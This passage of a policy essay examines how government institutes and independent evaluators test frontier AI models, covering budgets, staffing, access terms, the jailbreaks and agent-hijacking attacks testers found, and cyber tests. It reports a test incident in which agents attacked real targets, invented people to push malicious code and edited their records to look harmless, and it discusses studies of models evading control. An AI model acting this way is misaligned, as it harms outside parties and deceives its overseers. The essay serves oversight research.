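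### Why cheap tests understate what a model can do

Computing power limits testing because a model may need a lot of it to show what it can do. An AI agent works on a long task in steps, and each step uses tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Testers normally set a maximum number of tokens. If the limit is low, the agent may fail a task that it could have finished by working for longer, correcting its mistakes or starting again.

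*More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the AI Security Institute, measured how much more models can do with more computing power. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On short cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

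Around 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model succeeded in the simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important ones in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A tester with little money could place a model below a threshold when the developer, with a larger budget, would find the model above it.

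Suppose tokens cost $5 per million and an institute gives a model ten attempts at each of 78 tasks. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the evaluation costs $9,750 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $195,000 with a limit of 50 million. Testing 50 models a year at the higher limit would cost $9.75 million, almost all of CAISI's allocation.

Low token limits also make progress look slower. The institute's earlier estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million. If the same correction applied to the whole period, the doubling time would be about three months. A developer's closed model that is four to seven months ahead of open-weight models could then complete cyber tasks about 2.6 to 5.2 times as long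 as they can, instead of 1.8 to 2.8 times.

The disadvantage is probably smaller outside cybersecurity and software engineering, the only fields where AISI has found a link between a task's length and its cost. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In earlier work, AISI warned that a very high limit can waste money on unproductive tokens. It is now trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, both of which would help a small government tester.

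MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the briefing's remark that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This supports the expertise explanation when it comes to running the tests, but is much weaker support for the idea that only developers could write the rules. A law could require developers to test at several budgets and report whether the score was still rising at the highest one. The officials drafting it would need to know about the problem, which a government institute has now described in public, but they would not need the computing power to run the tests.

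### How CAISI lost its directors

Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that NIST also had no permanent director at the time. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's leader in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, a decision Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

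Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that the delay in finding a permanent replacement was dangerous, given how fast American and Chinese AI was developing. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

The center may also have lost other senior people. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Some people see an advantage in this, since officials closer to the president might get more attention and money. Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference in the center's findings.

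CAISI kept some respected researchers. In July, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended and had co-founded ARC, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4. Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

### Unable to hire, or unwilling to pay?

Pay is the best evidence that governments could not have built up testing teams even if they had wanted to. In October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, because pay in the field had risen sharply and the top AI companies offered prestige and a chance to learn. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made a similar point about CAISI at a congressional hearing in July 2026.

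Some people who join the government give up investments as well as higher salaries. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

The EU had trouble filling senior posts too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff by then, but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

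The gap between government and company pay can't explain why Britain has so many more testers than the United States. UK AISI's ceiling of about $195,000 almost matches the ordinary federal maximum of $195,200, and NIST has special authority to pay senior researchers more. The same salary may buy more in London than in Washington or San Francisco, where CAISI has its offices. Still, UK AISI built a staff of about 100 while paying far less than the companies.

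The clearer difference is money. According to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more support, NIST received $1.85 billion, of which $10 million, or about half of one percent, went to CAISI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million a year, but the bill he sponsored to give it a permanent legal basis provides $20 million. He proposed an amendment for the larger sum but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling.

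The EU also chose to keep costs down. Its member states learned in early 2024 that the AI Office would need about 100 people but that the long-term budget had no extra money for it, Euronews (2024) reported. A later study by the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

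Governments also restrict who they hire. CAISI employs only US citizens. The AI Office requires its contract staff to be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a general selection test. These rules may have good reasons, especially where the work involves national secrets, but they exclude many people who could test a model.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. An office that can't find qualified people would normally keep its vacancies open, so this points to a shortage of money or leadership more than of applicants. Burns's case does too, because the government found someone from a leading developer who was willing to take the job, and then removed him.

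The United States could afford to match the companies' pay, though CAISI could not from its own allocation. Paying thirty testers $2 million each would cost $60 million a year, which is six times CAISI's allocation but about 3% of NIST's. The political difficulty might be greater than the financial one, because each tester would earn five times as much as the president.

In the summer of 2023, no amount of money could have closed the gap between governments and AI companies before Anthropic published its policy that September. Within a year, Britain showed that a government could hire a competent team. After that, the remaining gap in the United States resulted mostly from how much Congress and two administrations decided to spend.

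The developers' rules may have contributed to the gap. Voluntary frameworks could have reassured legislators, who would then have seen less need to pay for government testers. In the experiments on private regulation, modest voluntary programs reduced support for strict environmental laws in a similar way. There is little direct evidence that this happened in AI, and some evidence that developers did not want weak government testers. For example, OpenAI had urged policymakers by August 2026 to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News.

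More staff would not necessarily have led to government rules either. UK AISI has the most testers and money of the three government bodies but no regulatory power. The AI Office's safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI, but it belongs to a regulator that can demand information from developers and fine them.

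## What government institutes were allowed to test and what they found

If governments knew little about frontier AI in 2023 mainly because they couldn't test unreleased models, they should have learned a lot once developers gave them access. UK AISI and CAISI have had partial, intermittent access since 2024.

### From the Bletchley promises to signed agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, voluntarily agreed to do so. The promise to "work together" did not specify which models governments would get or for how long.

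UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, but few companies took part at first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, summarized a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before releasing them. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3, the most powerful publicly available model.

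These delays help distinguish a shortage of staff from a shortage of access. UK AISI had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, so it had people who could have tested Claude 3, but Anthropic hadn't given it permission.

CAISI got its first formal access in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to share major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their accounts in November and December.

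In November 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the promises binding, but the bill was delayed. Chi Onwurah, who chaired Parliament's technology committee, warned that the government might be trying to align itself with the Trump camp, which opposed AI regulation. If she was right, what British officials knew had little to do with why access stayed voluntary.

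CAISI widened its access on May 5, 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of still-unreleased advanced models.

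### What the testers could see

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes what the institute needed for testing. AISI wanted a model with its safeguards removed as well as the version meant for the public, the ability to switch other protections on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. It also wanted regular discussions with the staff who knew the model best.

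Time was another concern. The institute estimated that its quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that its most thorough assessments could take several weeks. To save testing time, it designed its experiments and drafted its reports before the model arrived. It was also considering doing most of the work on a similar model available earlier, though nobody knew how similar the two would have to be.

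OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company had provided to the institutes, as does Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both were published in September 2025, and the table combines them with later information.

| Kind of access | What the institutes got |
|---|---|
| Models before release | Yes, when the developer agreed |
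| Safeguards-removed models | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and frequently for CAISI by May 2026 |
| Design of the safeguards | Yes, including prototypes and the companies' internal rules on harmful content |
| Readings from the safeguards during a test | Classifier scores from Anthropic, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models |
| Fine-tuning | UK AISI asked for it in 2024, but neither company mentioned it in 2025 |
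| Weights | Neither company mentioned them |
| Information on training | None for UK AISI as of May 2026 |

UK AISI had much better access than ARC had to GPT-4. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and built special versions of its safeguards for UK AISI to attack.

The most important gap is in the last row. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers did not learn how companies train and build their best models. Without that information, they can't check whether a model saw a test's answers during training. The institute can reduce this problem by writing its own tests and keeping them private, and it has asked developers for guarantees that they won't record its questions. It still can't tell from a test which part of the training produced a dangerous ability, or whether the next model is likely to have more of it.

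Unlike most outside testers, CAISI has agreements that allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across the government take part. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The taskforce could combine a developer's model, CAISI's testers and other agencies' knowledge of threats, the three inputs that supposedly only developers had. But there is little public information about what the taskforce has found.

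### Flaws that the developers had missed

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped the testers understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the version OpenAI released.

They found two security flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. At first they thought the flaws were harmless, because other protections stopped an attacker from using them. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

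CAISI had the specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI that it needed to find this attack. OpenAI had already released the product, so its own testing had missed a serious problem that a small government team found.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and concentrated on biological weapons. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

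UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user.

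Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that protect Claude. The testers found ways to disguise harmful material so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic could fix most of these individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards.

These accounts come mainly from the companies, which decided what to disclose and had an interest in showing that cooperation worked. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute benefited from non-public tools and details. OpenAI added that some of the failures would be much harder to find without that help. The findings partly support the expertise explanation, because the testers depended on information that only the developers had. They also show that people outside the companies could use that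 information.

The improvements of 2025 did not hold up for long against UK AISI's own methods. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By May, it had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, and its red team had gotten hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

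These findings changed products, but neither company reported that any of them had changed its frontier safety framework. Anthropic came closest, saying that the institutes had helped it test its assumptions about what evidence it needed and had identified places where its threat models might need more support. Thresholds depend on threat models, so the institutes may have influenced the framework indirectly. But while government testers could expect a company to fix a safeguard flaw they found, they had no comparable way to get a threshold changed if they thought it was wrong.

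### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because the company feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its own results six days after the announcement.

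AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test the institute used. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

The other kind of test simulates an attack on a whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. The model got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

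Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because they had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, the model was still improving when the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained entry, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

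A month later, a newer version of the model completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on the corporate attack could easily be chance. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

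In this case UK AISI confirmed a danger that Anthropic had already announced. Anthropic had decided to restrict the model before UK AISI published any results, though the institute may have shared them with the company earlier. The published findings were probably more useful to people outside Anthropic, who could compare the company's claims with an independent test. UK AISI also used the findings to urge organizations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good records of activity.

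UK AISI also had to revise its own forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but it later shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). The institute could calculate this trend because it ran the same tests on models from several companies, sometimes before release. Developers normally have early access only to their own models, so the institute may have had a better view of the trend than any of them.

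In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

### The incident during UK AISI's own tests

Access to dangerous models also gave UK AISI some of the developers' problems. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were taking a cybersecurity test. The agents had been acting against real people and organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026).

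The test compared two simulated networks and used seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent took actions outside the task. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

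These figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. They are not general rates of misbehavior. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, although this doesn't explain every case.

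UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It had no system for watching the tests as they ran, and the behavior went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. Staff then contained it in about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that some attempts had come close to succeeding.

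UK AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It already knew about the general problem, having introduced a benchmark in March to measure whether agents can break out of sealed test environments. In this incident, the institute had given the agents an internet connection, so they did not need to break out.

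UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By October 1, it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The incident is evidence that government testers are not necessarily more careful than companies. It does not support leaving the work to developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own that summer. UK AISI did learn firsthand how these models behave when they have a hard task and few restrictions, so it no longer had to rely on a developer's description.

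The institute soon tested for this behavior directly. On September 28, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time in simulations. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier, so the result was published too late for anyone outside the institute and the company to use it in arguing about whether to release the model.

### Seventeen days without new models

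In September 2026, UK AISI lost access to new models for a reason unrelated to its abilities. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days earlier, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official justified the request on the grounds that the companies were American and said it was the usual policy for new frontier models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month.

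The companies restored access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted, because that access depends on the companies' goodwill.

There is no sign that work on British rules slowed during the interruption, though it should have if access is what allows governments to write rules. On the day the new models came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. On October 12, just after access returned, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the safety practices that the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute based these on three years of testing, and it still had what it had learned from earlier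 models when it lost access to the newest ones.

However, seventeen days is too short to be a good test. For roughly the first week, the institute's own pause would have kept it from running its riskiest cyber tests on the new models anyway. A year-long gap would probably do much more damage, because models improve so quickly that the institute's knowledge would soon be out of date.

The episode is more informative about who controls access, because one government asked the developers to withhold models from another, apparently without needing a new law. The White House could influence who tested the models without understanding them better than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

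### What happens when a government stops publishing

CAISI, by contrast, stopped publishing its reports without any announcement that it had lost access to models. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. By November, the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to two former officials whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News.

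CAISI's staff may know as much as before, or more. If VandeHei is right that the administration has held back several unreleased models, some officials are making decisions that presumably draw on test results. But members of Congress and state legislators can't use findings they haven't seen when they write laws. When a government institute keeps its results secret, they have much the same knowledge gap as when a developer does.

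UK AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It has good reason to, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Publishing the general result of a test is usually much less dangerous, and the institute's report on Mythos Preview shows that a government can do so within days.

### What governments now know for themselves

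On November 29, 2026, UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave the institute's most important judgment so far in a four-page letter to Burnham. The government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day.

They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also thought that AI capable of improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they were highly uncertain about this.

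UK AISI has tested many of these safety techniques, so it can describe their present weaknesses from experience. Its view of self-improvement is harder to assess, because it concerns how companies use AI to build their next models, and the institute has had little information about how companies train their models. The directors may have relied partly on what developers told them or published.

Given the letter, developers probably also lacked some of the knowledge that governments lacked in 2023, rather than keeping it to themselves. In October 2024, UK AISI judged that the science was too new for an outside test to certify a model as safe. Two years later, it found no reliable evidence that the available methods would work on much stronger systems. If developers had such evidence, they would have every reason to show it to the institute.

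UK AISI can now judge a model's cyber abilities without relying on the developer's claims, as long as it can test the model. It can also find weaknesses in safeguards that the developer missed, if the developer explains how the safeguards work. It knows much less about training, and it can't test an internal model that a company chooses not to share. AISI's ability to test models weakens the deference claim's premise that developers know most, but much less so for internal models.

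Access to models has done less to produce risk thresholds. In October 2024, UK AISI said it had begun to identify the abilities that should trigger safeguards and aimed to specify in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that the country had not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

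Lack of access is a poor explanation for the missing thresholds, because by then the institute had been testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for about two years. The science was immature, which probably explains some of the delay. Another reason is that UK AISI is not a regulator. When it published its recommended practices in October, it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, while the committee thought a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

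## Independent evaluators and the terms on which developers admit them

UK AISI tested models for two years, during which no British body settled on risk thresholds. ARC Evals, the nonprofit testing team that later became METR, had helped devise the developers' frameworks before the institute existed. It was much smaller than UK AISI and had no official role.

### METR's part in the first framework

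METR, then called ARC Evals, says it came up with the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023 and that the first trial of one began that September. ARC Evals called the idea a "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic gave its own document the same name. When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework and helping to design tests of what models can do on their own.

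People who had never trained a frontier model therefore contributed at least part of the general design, in which a developer promises to stop if its models gain dangerous abilities before the matching protections are ready. Anthropic supplied details such as the safety levels.

It is less clear whether METR could have produced the design without access to models. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release, which probably helped it judge which tests were practical. But OpenAI had limited ARC Evals' access, and writing the promise itself didn't require test results. Results from GPT-4 also could not have shown where to put a threshold for a far more capable model.

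METR's role is strong evidence that developers did not write the rules alone. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could have written them without access to models, because METR had some access. METR also could not bind a company, so its idea became a rule only when Anthropic chose to adopt it.

### How an outside test works

OpenAI has used outside assessors in three ways since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some run their own tests for a particular danger, some review the company's methods, and some are specialists who try the model and report how much it would help someone in their field.

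OpenAI asks for a review of its methods when outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible to find out what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI judged that few organizations outside the major developers had the equipment and skill to do this. It shared its results with outside assessors over several weeks, changed its procedure in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their advice. The case supports the expertise explanation only for running the experiment, since the assessors found gaps in work they could not have done themselves.

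An assessor who wants to test a new OpenAI model signs a non-disclosure agreement and normally gets a version intended for the public. OpenAI provides a version without safeguards, or lets the assessor read the model's reasoning, when it thinks the test requires it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

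Independent evaluators often have a week or less to test a new model. Studies of a company's own systems can last longer. In one that METR lists, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

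Assessors also need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The sample clauses OpenAI released define its confidential information to include unreleased models, all their outputs, the assessor's own work and the contract's terms. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it when the assessor wants to publish. An assessor who found a model too dangerous to release might therefore need OpenAI's permission to say so while the company kept it internal. One clause ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

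OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review, but published reports can't show how often a company withheld permission or what it asked an assessor to change.

### Checking the developer's own argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models pose little risk. For the first of these reviews, Anthropic gave METR both its full draft and a version without the passages it planned to keep from the public (METR, 2025). METR asked for more evidence, in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review.

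The next year, METR examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of a model automating AI research. It read five passages that the public could not, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and explained how the two differed.

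A reviewer in this position can spot a bad inference or a claim with too little evidence, but will find it much harder to notice a fact that the company left out.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit, had this access to all four companies' models for a month, though the companies normally can't study one another's internal models.

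### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch harm during internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gave two more reasons for giving evaluators deeper access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). One is that the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. The other is that a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

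That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

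METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

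Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. It is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. The British government therefore helps fund an evaluator that probably has more access to Anthropic than UK AISI does.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to look well supervised. It was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and its presentation to investors that week covered safety at length.

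### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Evaluators accept some such delays. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, gives developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm. But a delay could keep a criticism out of the debate until the company has released the model.

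On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. They include Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes models' internal workings.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
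| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and their raw reasoning |
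| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

The longer placements give evaluators far more time than they used to have. Six Apollo staff working full time for four months would put in close to 4,000 hours, while SecureBio's scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking to GPT-5.5.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for computing power, but not for their work. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report those requests and any refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

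Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will get the full version, so it could learn of a danger in an internal model without the public ever hearing about it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

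Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers made the same complaint, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

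Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly arguing about the scope of the assignment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

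Under the announced plan, Apollo would work in two stages to check four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining control, that demanding tests did not bring out such behavior, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The plan may have included a narrow first stage, but Apollo could learn little about the third claim from records of one part of one model's training, because that claim concerns what models did after OpenAI began using them internally.

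METR now has employee-like access at Anthropic, while OpenAI gives it an agreed set of records from one training run. The access differs because each company decided how much to show METR, not because of METR's expertise, which is the same in both cases.

### What evaluators can see that governments cannot

METR now has access to parts of the training process that UK AISI could not access as of May 2026. At OpenAI, it can compare versions of a model from different points in a training run and read what the model did during the run. This may allow METR to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared and whether the company's monitors missed it. At Anthropic, METR's staff can also ask employees about the company's practices, and Anthropic encourages employees to answer as they would answer a colleague.

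OpenAI's first assessments cover whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. They do not give the assessors the secret knowledge of weapons that CAISI can get through other agencies. METR may now know more than the government institutes about how a company manages its models, but less about what an attacker could do with them.

Most of the results published so far come from the earlier, shorter exercises. METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reading thousands of log entries on laptops that OpenAI provided. Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's two reports are still to come. It is too early to know whether deeper access will lead any company to change its framework rather than just fix a particular flaw.

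### Choosing one's own referee

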